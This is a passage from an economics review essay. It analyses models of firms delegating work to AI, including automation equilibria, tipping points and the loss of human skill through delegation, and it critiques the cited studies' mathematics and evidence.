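The numbers in the table are invented, but *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) shows how such a pattern can arise. Its example is a retailer that decides what to recommend to customers and what to stock. Without AI, the retailer recommends its bestseller to everyone. This is the right product for a share r of customers, and the stock manager always has it ready because the recommendation never changes. With AI, every customer gets the right recommendation, but a stock manager who cannot see the recommendations still orders the bestseller.

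Let A be the value of a right recommendation, S the value of having the recommended product in stock, and J the larger value of getting both right in a business where neither is worth anything without the other. The weight m measures how modular the firm is, meaning how far each decision pays off by itself. The firm's expected return is then

- without AI: m(rA + S) + (1 − m)rJ
- with AI alone: m(A + rS) + (1 − m)rJ
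- with AI and communication: m(A + S) + (1 − m)J, minus the cost of the messages.

The table uses r = ½, A = 2, S = 3, J = 10 and a cost of 1 per message. The firm sends a message only when the right product is not the bestseller.

| | Fully modular (m = 1) | Half modular (m = ½) | Not modular (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| AI alone | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| AI and communication | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |

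AI alone raises the return only if A is larger than S. A firm that is not modular at all gains nothing from AI alone, but gains most when it also lets the two decision-makers communicate. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Amazon, whose customers may buy a second-best product if it is in stock, with Stitch Fix, which posts clothes to customers and earns nothing from those they send back.

By this account, a tightly coupled organisation has little reason to try AI in one department and a lot to gain from redesigning everything. Outsiders would see a long delay and then a jump in adoption, even without any influence from other firms.

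### Evidence on complements to AI

Some firms do seem to lose from AI at first. Using US Census data, McElheran and others found that productivity fell by 2 per cent after firms adopted AI. This is consistent with the move from 10 to 8 in the example, though training costs or poor products could also explain it.

A proper test needs firms in all four cells of the table. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, come close to this with data on 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020. The lean startup method means testing early versions of a product on customers and revising it based on their feedback. Startups that combined AI with this method developed more products in less time, while either one alone had limited benefits. The type of AI also had to fit the way a firm tested its products. AI that searches for new opportunities worked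 well with prototypes when a firm developed a first release, and AI that refines existing processes worked well with controlled experiments on later releases. The results held when Wang and Wu used local government policies as an outside source of variation in AI adoption. But they counted products, and a firm can release more products without delegating more decisions.

Other firms may not know what to change. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. These startups found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the rest, mostly in product development and strategy. If firms that reorganise reveal how they did it, each one makes the next more likely to follow, so complementary changes within firms also create feedback between them. But the researchers supplied the information in this experiment,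 so we do not know how much of it would spread without them.

Firms with more of the complements to AI should also adopt it earlier. According to Chatterji and colleagues, US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than others, and spent relatively more on research and on selling and administration. They take this as a sign of earlier investment in organisational capabilities, though large companies might adopt first for many other reasons. They also cite work showing that startups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. A new firm has no existing organisation to change, so it can adopt AI and a suitable structure at the same time. Entry by such firms would raise delegation in an industry even if established firms delegated no more than before.

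A complement can also lie outside the firm. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, used patents to measure each technological field's readiness for AI, meaning how far AI had become part of the field. Among Chinese listed firms from 2016 to 2022, AI raised productivity more in fields that were ready for it. The effect on stability depends on who makes a field ready. If delegation by some firms produces the data and standards that others need, readiness makes the response curve steeper. If readiness comes from elsewhere, it shifts the curve, as the control parameter c does. Zeng and colleagues trace improvements in readiness mainly to academic research, which suggests that readiness shifts the curve.

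None of these studies shows which functions a firm must change together before it can delegate one of them. The data are often too coarse for that. A German study in Castellacci's review, for example, pooled its records on five areas of application into one index.

### The highest and the lowest equilibrium

A game with strategic complementarity between firms has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. One can find both by starting all firms at either their highest or their lowest possible choices and following their best responses.

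In the invented population at c = 10 per cent, if nobody delegates at first, the firms that delegate regardless of what others do bring the share to 10 per cent. The share then rises to 12.2 per cent, then 13.3, and settles at 14.6, the lowest equilibrium. If everybody delegates at first, the share falls to 90 per cent, then 87.8, and settles at 85.4, the highest equilibrium. Complementarity guarantees that a lowest and a highest equilibrium exist, but they can be the same, as they are at c = 5 per cent, where both sequences end at 5.8 per cent.

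Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that these bounds contain every equilibrium and also every choice that a player could justify by assuming that the others are rational, that those others assume the same, and so on. If players learn from experience in any of a wide range of ways, their choices eventually stay within the bounds. This helps with the problem of expectations in the Brock–Durlauf model. If the two equilibria coincide, firms' initial expectations of one another do not matter much, since reasonable learning leads to the same equilibrium. If they differ, the theorem does not determine where between them the firms end up.

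The bounds also move in a predictable direction as outside conditions change. In the example, better AI raises both. But the theorem does not give the distance between the bounds or how fast firms approach them, so it cannot be used to predict whether recovery will slow.

### When automating is best whatever others do

A firm that automates can harm other firms without influencing their decisions. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a model in which workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less, so each firm's automation reduces every firm's revenue.

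A firm saves s on every task it automates, which is the wage minus the price of AI. The lost spending costs all N firms together ℓ per task, and since they share demand equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of it. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how fast the difficulty grows. If firm i automates a share αᵢ of its tasks, its profit changes, per task it has, by

(s − ℓ/N)αᵢ − (k/2)αᵢ² − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of the other firms' shares).

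The other firms' automation appears only in the last term, which firm i cannot affect. Its best choice is therefore

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k,

whatever its rivals do, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Game theorists call such a choice dominant.

One of their numerical examples has seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3 per task and k = 1. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would automate 35 per cent, and both owners and workers would be better off.

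When k is zero, every task is equally easy to automate and the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If AI costs 0.8 per task, s is 0.2, and a firm that automates gains 0.15 per task whatever the others do. But if all seven automate, each loses 0.15.

The response curve in this model is a horizontal line, at 65 per cent in the first example. However good AI becomes, the line crosses the diagonal once and recovery is as fast as firms' reviews allow. If wages fall as automation spreads, as in one of the paper's extensions, the saving from AI shrinks and the line slopes downwards. Firms then push the share back towards its resting point, so recovery is even faster.

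Since firms do not respond to one another, an agreement to limit automation would not last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task of ℓ(1 − 1/N), equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals. In the example, a tax of 0.30 would reduce automation to 35 per cent. If the government repealed the tax, firms would go straight back to 65 per cent, because there is no second stable state at the lower level.

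### When payroll keeps human work profitable

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, also assume that wages support demand, but their model has two stable states. Lost demand costs a firm the same whether or not it has automated in the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, but in *The Reverse Big Push* it costs a firm with a full human team more. Each firm that automates therefore gives the others a reason to follow.

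Their example is a local service business such as a law office or a design studio. It can keep its whole team and let them use AI, or it can use AI to replace a share d of the team. It pays for AI by use, so its AI bill falls when it has fewer customers, but it has to meet payroll even in bad months. The full team earns more from each customer, though, because people can adapt the work to the customer and check it.

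Let y be the share of firms that keep their teams, so that the delegation share x is 1 − y. A firm's gain from keeping its team is

g(y) = κM(y) − dTw(y),

where M is the size of the local market, κ is the extra margin that a full team earns per unit of market size, T is the number of people in a team and w is the wage. (Banerjee and Wang write this as G(x), with x for the human share.) The first term is what the team adds and the second is the wages that automation would save. Market size is outside demand plus a share μ of all local wages.

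When more firms automate, local wages add up to less and the market shrinks, so the gain from keeping a team falls. The wage itself also falls, which makes a team cheaper and works in the other direction. Provided that the first effect is stronger, g rises with y, and there are three cases:

- If g(0) > 0, a firm would keep its team even if all others had automated, so every firm keeps its team.
- If g(1) < 0, a firm would automate even if all others kept their teams, so every firm automates.
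- If g(0) < 0 < g(1), both outcomes are stable, and an unstable point separates them where g = 0.

The result of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas corresponds to the second case. With a fixed wage, the cases depend on how d compares with two cutoffs. Let q be the size of the market divided by total payroll when all firms keep their teams. A firm then keeps its own team if κq exceeds d. If all others have automated, the market has shrunk by μd relative to that payroll, and the firm keeps its team only if κ(q − μd) exceeds d. Solving for d gives

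d₁ = κq/(1 + κμ) and d₂ = κq.

Below d₁ every firm keeps its team, above d₂ every firm automates, and between them both outcomes are possible.

### How wide is the range?

Banerjee and Wang calculate numerical values for the cutoffs. They take q from the 2022 US Economic Census, in which professional services' receipts were 2.61 times payroll, and μ from estimates of how many other local jobs depend on each job. They choose plausible margins for κ.

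| Scenario | q | μ | κ | d₁ | d₂ | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low feedback | 2.43 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 18.7% | 19.4% | 0.8 |
| Central | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 35.9% | 39.2% | 3.3 |
| High feedback | 3.15 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 55.1% | 63.0% | 7.9 |

In the central scenario, two stable states exist only while AI can replace between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. If that share grew by two percentage points a year, the economy would pass through the range in less than two years. The hysteresis is also small, because once the economy had switched to the other state, a fall of little more than three points would reverse the switch.

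Other adjustments shrink the range further. If the wage falls by 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in employment, the range narrows from 3.3 to 1.2 points. If displaced workers quickly recover half their lost earnings in other local jobs, it narrows to about 1.7.

κ is the least certain number. Banerjee and Wang base it on economy-wide markups, which do not compare human teams with AI, and they describe the exercise as an illustration. If AI working alone earned as much from an additional customer as a full team, κ would be zero and each firm would automate regardless of what the others did. Better AI probably lowers κ as well as raising d, which would bring firms closer to that outcome.

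### Recovery at a constant rate

Banerjee and Wang first assume that firms reconsider at a rate ρ and look only at current profit. In terms of the delegation share,

dx/dt = −ρx below the unstable point, and

dx/dt = ρ(1 − x) above it.

Suppose no firm has automated and a few then do so by mistake. As long as the share of automated firms stays below the unstable point, every firm that reconsiders goes back to a full team, and the deviation shrinks at the rate ρ. This rate does not depend on d, the share of a team that AI can replace. If firms reconsider once a year on average, a small deviation halves in 0.7 years both when d is 10 per cent and when it is just below d₂.

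With the central numbers, the unstable point, by contrast, falls from a delegation share of 96 per cent when d is 36 per cent to 48 per cent when d is 37.5 per cent and 4 per cent when d is 39 per cent. At d₂ it reaches zero, and all firms switch. As with identical thresholds, an observer who tracked only the speed of recovery would see no change before d reaches d₂.

Recovery is even less informative when firms look ahead. A firm that can reconsider only occasionally cares about the market it will face until its next chance, which depends on what other firms do. It does best to automate now if all expect automation to spread, and to keep or rebuild a team if all expect teams to return. For d = 37.5 per cent, annual reviews, no switching costs and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, Banerjee and Wang's formulas imply that either expectation can be self-fulfilling whenever between 1 and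 92 per cent of firms have automated. With reviews every five years, the range is 14 to 80 per cent. The population can then leave its old state because firms' expectations of one another change, without a large shock or any sign of slowing recovery.

With two stable states, a temporary tax on automation could have a permanent effect. If firms are short-sighted, the government could repeal the tax once delegation fell below the unstable point, and firms would still return to the human state and stay there. With forward-looking firms, the tax would have to last longer. In the example with annual reviews, it would have to last until fewer than 1 per cent of firms were still automated.

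### What differences between firms would change

Real firms have different costs. Banerjee and Wang add a cost εᵢ that firm i bears if it keeps its team. If F(g) is the share of firms whose cost is below g, the human share satisfies y = F(g(y)). The slope of F(g(y)) is f(g)g′(y), where f(g) is the density of firms at the point of indifference. The recovery rate becomes ρ(1 − f(g)g′(y)), which can now fall to zero, as in the other threshold models.

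The slope must also exceed 1 somewhere, which is hard to achieve with the central numbers. When all other firms automate, a firm's gain from keeping its team falls by only κμd, or about 3.4 per cent of its full payroll. If the costs εᵢ follow a bell curve, the slope can exceed 1 only if their standard deviation is below about 1.4 per cent of payroll. In the high-feedback scenario, the standard deviation must be below about 3.4 per cent.

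The table compares identical firms with firms whose costs have a standard deviation of 1 per cent of payroll, assuming annual reviews.

| Share of a team that AI can replace | Identical firms: unstable point | Identical firms: recovery rate | Different firms: low stable state | Different firms: recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 96% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 37% | 64% | 1 | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| 37.4% | 51% | 1 | 6.2% | 0.58 |
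| 37.6% | 45% | 1 | 15.3% | 0.19 |
| 38% | 33% | 1 | none | – |

Small differences between firms therefore produce the slowing that does not occur when all firms are identical, but almost all of it occurs within the last percentage point of d. These differences also shrink the range with two stable states from 3.3 points to about a third of a point.

Firms almost certainly differ by more than this. Among the industries in Banerjee and Wang's data, receipts range from 2.43 times payroll in accounting to 3.15 times in advertising. At κ = 0.15, that difference alone changes the gain from keeping a team by about 11 per cent of payroll. If the gain had a standard deviation across firms of 5 per cent of payroll, the slope would never exceed 0.27. Lost payroll would then amplify the effect of better AI by a little over a third at most, and delegation would rise without a jump. On these numbers,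 the feedback from lost payroll is too weak to create two stable states by itself in an economy of varied firms, though it could add to other kinds of feedback.

Public agencies have no customers to lose, but many depend on revenue from taxes on wages. If automation by firms reduced that revenue and agencies responded by replacing staff with AI, delegation would spread from firms to government. Delegation by agencies would lead to further delegation only if their staff cuts also shrank the market or the tax base.

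### Telling the two models apart

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as a sign that firms are heading into the trap they describe. But a wave of such cuts would fit either model, since firms might automate because it is profitable whatever others do, or because others have automated. Data on how firms responded to news about competitors can't distinguish the models either, because that news did not change payroll or demand.

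The two models predict different responses to a fall in demand from outside the local economy. In the basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the fall lowers profits but leaves the best level of automation unchanged, whereas in Banerjee and Wang's it makes human teams less profitable and leads more firms to automate. Researchers could compare service firms in towns that lost a large outside customer with firms in similar towns that did not. They would have to allow for falling local wages, which make teams cheaper, and for firms that cut staff only because they ran out of cash. If the work went to AI and stayed there after demand and wages had recovered, that would point to a second stable state, unless the firms had meanwhile lost the ability to return it to people.

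## Models in which lost skill sustains delegation

A claims handler who lets AI settle most of her files gets less practice. Her own decisions get worse, the AI looks better by comparison, and she hands over more files. This loop could create two stable states even for someone who works alone, because it doesn't depend on colleagues, customers or rivals.

### One person's skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks. Her skill is θ, the share of tasks she delegates is p, and the AI has a fixed skill θₐ. All three lie between 0 and 1. Then

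dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ],

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) stands for learning. She learns only from tasks she does herself, and learns more when she makes many errors. The term Δpθ stands for forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is her average loss from errors and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's. She delegates more when the AI's loss is smaller than hers, and κ sets how fast she adjusts.

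If an employer fixes p, only the first equation matters, and skill settles at

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

With the default value Δ = 2, her skill settles at 67 per cent if she delegates a fifth of her tasks and at 33 per cent if she delegates half. For each level of delegation between these extremes, skill settles at exactly one value, so forgetting alone does not create two stable states.

Two stable states appear once she can adjust p in response to results. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a saddle, a resting point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. There she is exactly as good as the AI, and learning balances forgetting:

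θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

For the default values θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2, this is a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third. If she delegates slightly more, her skill falls below the AI's, which gives her a reason to delegate still more.

The starting points that lead exactly to the saddle form a curve that separates the two basins. The curve rises with skill, so beginners end up delegating everything from a lower starting level of delegation than experts do. In a numerical solution, the curve is at about 24 per cent delegation for a skill of 0.4. Someone with that skill who starts by delegating 20 per cent of her tasks ends up fully skilled, while someone who starts at 30 per cent ends up delegating everything.

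### Better AI and the low-skill basin

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the curve moves down as θₐ rises, which enlarges the low-skill basin. When the AI's skill is 0.5, a person with a skill of 0.8 can delegate up to about 62 per cent of her tasks and still return to full skill, but this limit falls to 11 per cent when the AI's skill is also 0.8.

The table uses the default κ and Δ. Its last column gives an upper limit on how long someone who starts at a skill of 0.4 can perform better with AI than she would have without it. This limit is the time she would have taken to reach the AI's level through practice. The unit of time is arbitrary.

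| AI skill θₐ | Delegation limit for a person as skilled as the AI | Recovery rate of delegation at full skill | Time for a small delegation shock to halve | Longest possible advantage from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.27 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.12 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.03 | 23 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0.0075 | 92 | 22 |

Better AI thus makes delegation more dangerous and makes it look successful for longer. If AI keeps improving towards θₐ = 1, the equations imply that everyone who starts below full skill and delegates anything ends in the low-skill state, though this may take a very long time. In Huang and Vishnoi's version of this case, the AI's shortfall shrinks exponentially, and a person's shortfall cannot shrink as fast.

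Returning to the high-skill state is much harder than leaving it. In a more general version of the model, people who never practise keep a default skill θ_d, and the low-skill state is stable whenever the AI's skill exceeds θ_d. A decline in the AI's skill alone would therefore restore the high-skill state only if it fell to θ_d.

### Delegation recovers exponentially and skill does not

Suppose a fully skilled person briefly delegates a small share p of her tasks. With θ = 1, the second equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −κ(1 − θₐ)²p, so the shock fades at the rate

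κ(1 − θₐ)².

(The paper's proof swaps this rate with the one for the low-skill state, but the equations give the values in the order used here.) The rate falls to zero as θₐ approaches 1, where the saddle reaches the skilled state and that state loses its stability. Delegation therefore slows down before the switch. The rate depends on the square of the AI's shortfall, so it has already fallen by 84 per cent when θₐ has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

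Skill behaves differently. Let u = 1 − θ be a small skill gap, and suppose she delegates nothing. The first equation becomes du/dt ≈ −u², and its solution is

u(t) ≈ u₀/(1 + u₀t).

After a while the gap closes only as 1/t. Halving it takes about 11 units of time from a gap of 0.1 and 21 from 0.05. The formula doesn't include the AI's quality, so measured recovery of unaided skill would be very slow, and equally so with a poor AI or an excellent one.

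The 1/t law arises because the model squares errors. Huang and Vishnoi also consider errors raised to a power z, in which case the gap u follows du/dt ≈ −u^z. The gap then closes exponentially if z = 1 and more slowly than 1/t if z is above 2. Skill can therefore recover slowly because of how people learn from small errors, even with no tipping point nearby.

The two variables still affect each other during a shock. While delegation lasts, it widens any existing skill gap. A shock of 10 per cent enlarges a very small gap by about a third when θₐ is 0.5. When θₐ is 0.8, the shock takes longer to fade, so it enlarges the gap almost sixfold. In this model, a person with a skill of exactly 1 never loses any of it, whatever she delegates. This protection is a side effect of the factor θ(1 − θ), and real experts don't have it.

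Some remedies change the recovery rate as well as the basins. If an organisation adds a penalty λ to each delegated task, the rate becomes κ[(1 − θₐ)² + λ]. With λ = 0.05, the rate at θₐ = 0.9 is 0.18 instead of 0.03, and the skilled state remains stable even when the AI is perfect (θₐ = 1). If people instead react twice as strongly to evidence against AI as to evidence in its favour, the original rate doubles but still reaches zero at θₐ = 1.

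### When AI draws on the user's skill

A skilled lawyer may get better drafts from AI than a novice. Huang and Vishnoi allow for this by making the quality of the AI's work depend on the user's skill, with weight w. Both stable states remain for any w below 1, but delegation responds more weakly to skill. The recovery rate at full skill becomes κ(1 − w)²(1 − θₐ)², so a w of 0.5 cuts it to a quarter of its value at w = 0. An expert whose AI works almost as well as she does has little reason to stop delegating. If people also learn from reading the AI's answers, the low-skill state remains but moves up to a positive skill level.

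Delegation replaces practice in those variants, but *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) also considers AI that supports practice. Battu models a stock of adaptive capacity that people build by searching, diagnosing and experimenting. If AI replaces these activities, people invest less in that capacity, and the low-capacity state remains stable even after AI exposure goes back down. If AI complements exploration, the effect reverses. We therefore can't predict whether skill will rise or fall from the share of tasks done with AI alone.

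### Skill loss with social pressure

Park and colleagues describe the same loop with an extra term for the influence of others. Human capability is H, the delegation rate is D, and K is the capability of AI. If everyone is alike,

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

In the model, people learn at rate α and forget at rate β. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing almost all their skill. They delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects, respectively.

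For K below 1 there are again two stable states, full skill without delegation (H = 1, D = 0) and complete dependence (H = 0, D = 1), with a saddle between them. Near the skilled state, a small burst of delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), which falls linearly to zero as K rises to 1. At K = 1 the saddle merges with the skilled state, which becomes unstable.

The strength of social pressure, δ, does not appear in that eigenvalue. The pressure on each person is δD, and it acts on a quantity proportional to D, so its total effect is proportional to D² near the skilled state, where almost nobody delegates. The pressure matters only after a larger disturbance, and the response to such disturbances determines the size of the basin.

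The table shows the effect for K = 0.85 with the baseline values α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and γ = 0.5. The third column, found by solving the equations numerically, gives the largest burst of delegation from which a fully skilled population recovers.

| Social pressure δ | Skill and delegation at the saddle | Largest burst that fades | Recovery rate of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 and 20% | 40% | 0.075 |
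| 0.5 | 0.94 and 9% | 12% | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.96 and 6% | 6.6% | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.98 and 3% | 3.5% | 0.075 |

By this measure, network effects can therefore shrink the safe basin to less than a tenth of its size while small shocks fade exactly as before. Recoveries from small trials would not reveal that the basin had shrunk.

In this model, either skill loss or social pressure alone is enough to produce two stable states. The population can absorb a burst of delegation of 40 per cent with skill loss alone, 15 per cent with social pressure alone (δ = 0.5 and no forgetting), and 12 per cent with both. At these values, social pressure accounts for most of the population's vulnerability to such bursts, while skill loss makes the high-delegation state harder to leave.

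At the dependent state, δ does affect recovery. If a few people in that state start working unaided, delegation returns at the rate γK + δ, which is 0.93 for K = 0.85 and δ = 0.5. This rate stays positive even at K = 0, so in the model a fully dependent population would keep delegating to an AI that could do nothing. The model is therefore unrealistic when K is close to 0.

### The simulated collapse near K = 0.85

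In the equations, the skilled state disappears at K = 1, but Park and colleagues report a collapse at a much lower K in their simulations. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps and averaged skill over the last 20 steps. Mean skill was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the critical threshold where mean skill falls most steeply as K rises. They attribute the collapse to random fluctuations that push people out of the skilled basin while the skilled state still exists.

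The simulations, however, start with an average skill of 0.8 and a delegation rate of 10 per cent, not in the skilled state. At K = 0.85 the saddle lies at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation rate of 9 per cent, so the population begins with less skill and more delegation than the saddle. Under the equations, every such starting point leads to dependence even without noise. From the same start, the outcome of the noiseless equations changes from full skill to dependence as K rises past about 0.75.

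The simulations also include AI failures in 5 per cent of steps and a limit on the scope of tasks that AI can do, which neither equation includes. These features and the short runs may explain why the collapse came at 0.85 and not at 0.75. In the supplement, a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and 2 per cent delegation stays near full skill until K reaches 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on the population's starting point, and would be higher for a population with more initial skill.

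This also weakens the proposal to watch skill measurements for critical slowing down. Near the skilled state, skill recovers at the rate α(1 + ε), or about 0.05, for every K. Delegation recovers faster than that until K reaches about 0.90, so the slowest rate in the system stays the same until then. Skill scores would therefore show no extra slowing before the reported threshold. Delegation itself would be better to measure, as in the model of Huang and Vishnoi.

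Even there, measuring the recovery rate of delegation may not be very useful. In both models, the rate depends on how far AI falls short of a fully skilled person and on how quickly people adjust. The same holds in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, where AI spreads among experts only once it earns more than expert work, however fast skill erodes. An observer could measure the shortfall directly by testing AI against experts. Neither that test nor the recovery rate would show how strong forgetting and social pressure are.

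### How well do data support the model?

Park and colleagues take their forgetting rates from four studies of people who relied on AI, satellite navigation or autopilots. They fit each rate to a single observed decline, so the curve has to pass through the data point, and they acknowledge that this leaves no degrees of freedom. The rates also have different units, such as 0.047 per session for students and 0.002 per month for pilots. The simulations use a rate of 0.03 per step, but Park and colleagues don't specify how long a step lasts, so the model can't be used to predict when a collapse would happen.

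The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It substitutes each country's internet adoption for the delegation rate. Adoption ranges from 2 per cent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 per cent in Sweden in 2022. The model explains 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores.

Internet adoption is a poor proxy for delegation. A pupil with a connection may use it to look up a method, watch a lesson or play games, and almost all of the period predates generative AI. Adoption also rose over time in most places, so other changes over the same years could produce a similar fit. The OECD average fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began earlier and that countries with more internet use tended to lose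 more, but they agree that this does not establish a cause.

A more basic problem is that the fit takes delegation as an external input to the first equation and never uses the second. It therefore tests learning and forgetting under imposed delegation, where the first equation has one stable state at each level of delegation. Even a perfect fit would not test the feedback from lost skill to further delegation.

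The comparison with simpler models is doubtful too. An exponential decline fits better, explaining 96.1 per cent of the variation, but Park and colleagues count 16 parameters for it and only three for their own model. They prefer their model because it scores 521 against 547 on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Three shared parameters can hardly account for each country's starting level, so the model seems to take the 15 starting levels from the data. Counting those as parameters would raise its score to about 590 and reverse the ranking.

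Park and colleagues place real AI on the scale of K by dividing its test scores by those of human experts, capping the result at 1 and averaging it over four tests, which cover general knowledge, short programming tasks, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 and the newest model in their table, gets 0.96. A different estimate of how GPT-4 ranked on the bar exam lowers its average to 0.83, which is below the supposed threshold. Newer models have since superseded all of these, and tests on which AI already scores near the cap can no longer show much improvement.

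High scores on exam questions also do not show that AI can run a claims department. K should measure whether people have reason to delegate the actual work, including the checking. To measure this, an organisation would have to compare AI with its own staff on a random sample of its cases.

### How irreversible is the lost skill?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their supplement estimates that, with AI removed, going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units. They get this figure by applying the very slow initial learning rate, αε, to the whole recovery. But people learn faster as they regain skill, and solving the equation gives about 92 units. The main text reports 78 units for the same ε, and 28 if ε is 0.25.

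Forgetting half of full skill under complete delegation takes 23 units. Recovery therefore takes about four times as long as the loss, a serious but temporary delay. The population in the model stays dependent because people without skill prefer AI as long as it is available. To restore the skill, an authority would have to keep them from delegating until they had relearned it.

Partial practice may not preserve skill. In the first equation, forgetting at the baseline rates outpaces learning unless people do at least 37.5 per cent of tasks themselves. If they do 20 per cent, skill ends up below 1 per cent. The simulations look more favourable, since requiring 20 per cent practice at K = 0.9 left skill at 0.31 instead of 0.16, but they stop after 200 steps and include the limit on AI's scope. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, any fixed amount of practice preserves some skill, and 20 per cent practice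 preserves 11 per cent. How much practice to require thus depends on how forgetting works at low skill, where the two models differ.

### From a person to an organisation

An organisation can lose a skill even if no employee forgets it, for instance when the last person who could value a flood claim retires. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) lists what an organisation needs besides individual expertise, including apprenticeship, peer review and the transfer of unwritten knowledge. The paper calls the result of neglecting these "capability debt", because output holds up while the means of sustaining it weaken. In the equations, such losses would lower α and ε as well as H, so the organisation would relearn more slowly than any of its members.

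An organisation, unlike a single person, can concentrate practice in some of its staff. Suppose an insurer wants people to handle 20 per cent of its claims. If it spreads this work evenly, each handler keeps 11 per cent of full skill in one model and less than 1 per cent in the other. If a fifth of the staff instead handle all their claims without AI, they remain fully skilled and can check the AI's work and train others. Average skill across the staff is then 20 per cent.

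The population models support this distinction. Frigerio and colleagues find that lock-in is weaker when people stay with one way of working for longer, although the population may then split into experts and dependent users. When people switch often, they all have similar, partly eroded skills, and lock-in is stronger.

Retraining and slower forgetting also have different effects. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work only if a lone person who stops using AI can regain enough skill for others to copy her. In one example, where expert work is worth 1, the return begins once the benefit of AI falls below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold, because the lone person starts with almost no skill either way, but faster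 forgetting makes it easier for a population with mixed habits to become dependent on AI.

Staff turnover can lower an organisation's skill or help restore it. In some simulations, Park and colleagues replace 2 per cent of people per step and give newcomers the current average skill, so each generation starts with less skill than the last. A single insurer can avoid this by hiring experienced staff from its rivals. Once the rivals have delegated too, that supply runs out, so each insurer's ability to reverse its delegation depends on whether the others have delegated. Neither model includes this network effect, which arises from skill loss itself.

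The person in these models compares the quality of her work with that of AI, but an organisation such as an insurer also considers wages. If AI costs a tenth as much as a claims handler, the insurer may prefer it long before its judgement is as good as hers. In the model, K would then exceed 1 and the skilled state would no longer be stable. Delegation would rise even in a department that had lost no skill, and the loss of skill would matter only later, if the insurer wanted its staff to do the work again.

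## Evidence on lost skills and on taking functions back

Hysteresis would be the most direct evidence that delegation has two stable states, because researchers could observe it without estimating how strongly firms respond to one another. The test compares conditions on the day an organisation delegated a function with those on the day people took it back. For both dates, researchers need the AI's accuracy on a fixed sample of cases, its price, the wages of the staff who would otherwise do the work, and any legal duties. If the AI got 90 per cent of the sample right on the first date and 75 per cent on the second, and nothing else had changed, the hysteresis is 15 percentage points.

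Slow reactions can make delegation differ between the way up and the way down even when there is only one stable state. Suppose firms ignore one another and reconsider once a year on average, and the share that would delegate under current conditions rises by two percentage points a year, then falls at the same pace. Actual delegation lags about two points behind that share in both directions, so a plot of delegation against conditions shows a loop about four points wide. If conditions change half as fast, this loop shrinks by half, while a loop between two stable states keeps most of its width.

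Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem. A bank may delegate a task to an AI product because it overrates the product, then take the task back when it discovers the mistake. The product was equally bad on both dates, so the relevant gap is between what managers believed about it when they delegated and what they believed when they reversed the decision. Few organisations record those beliefs.

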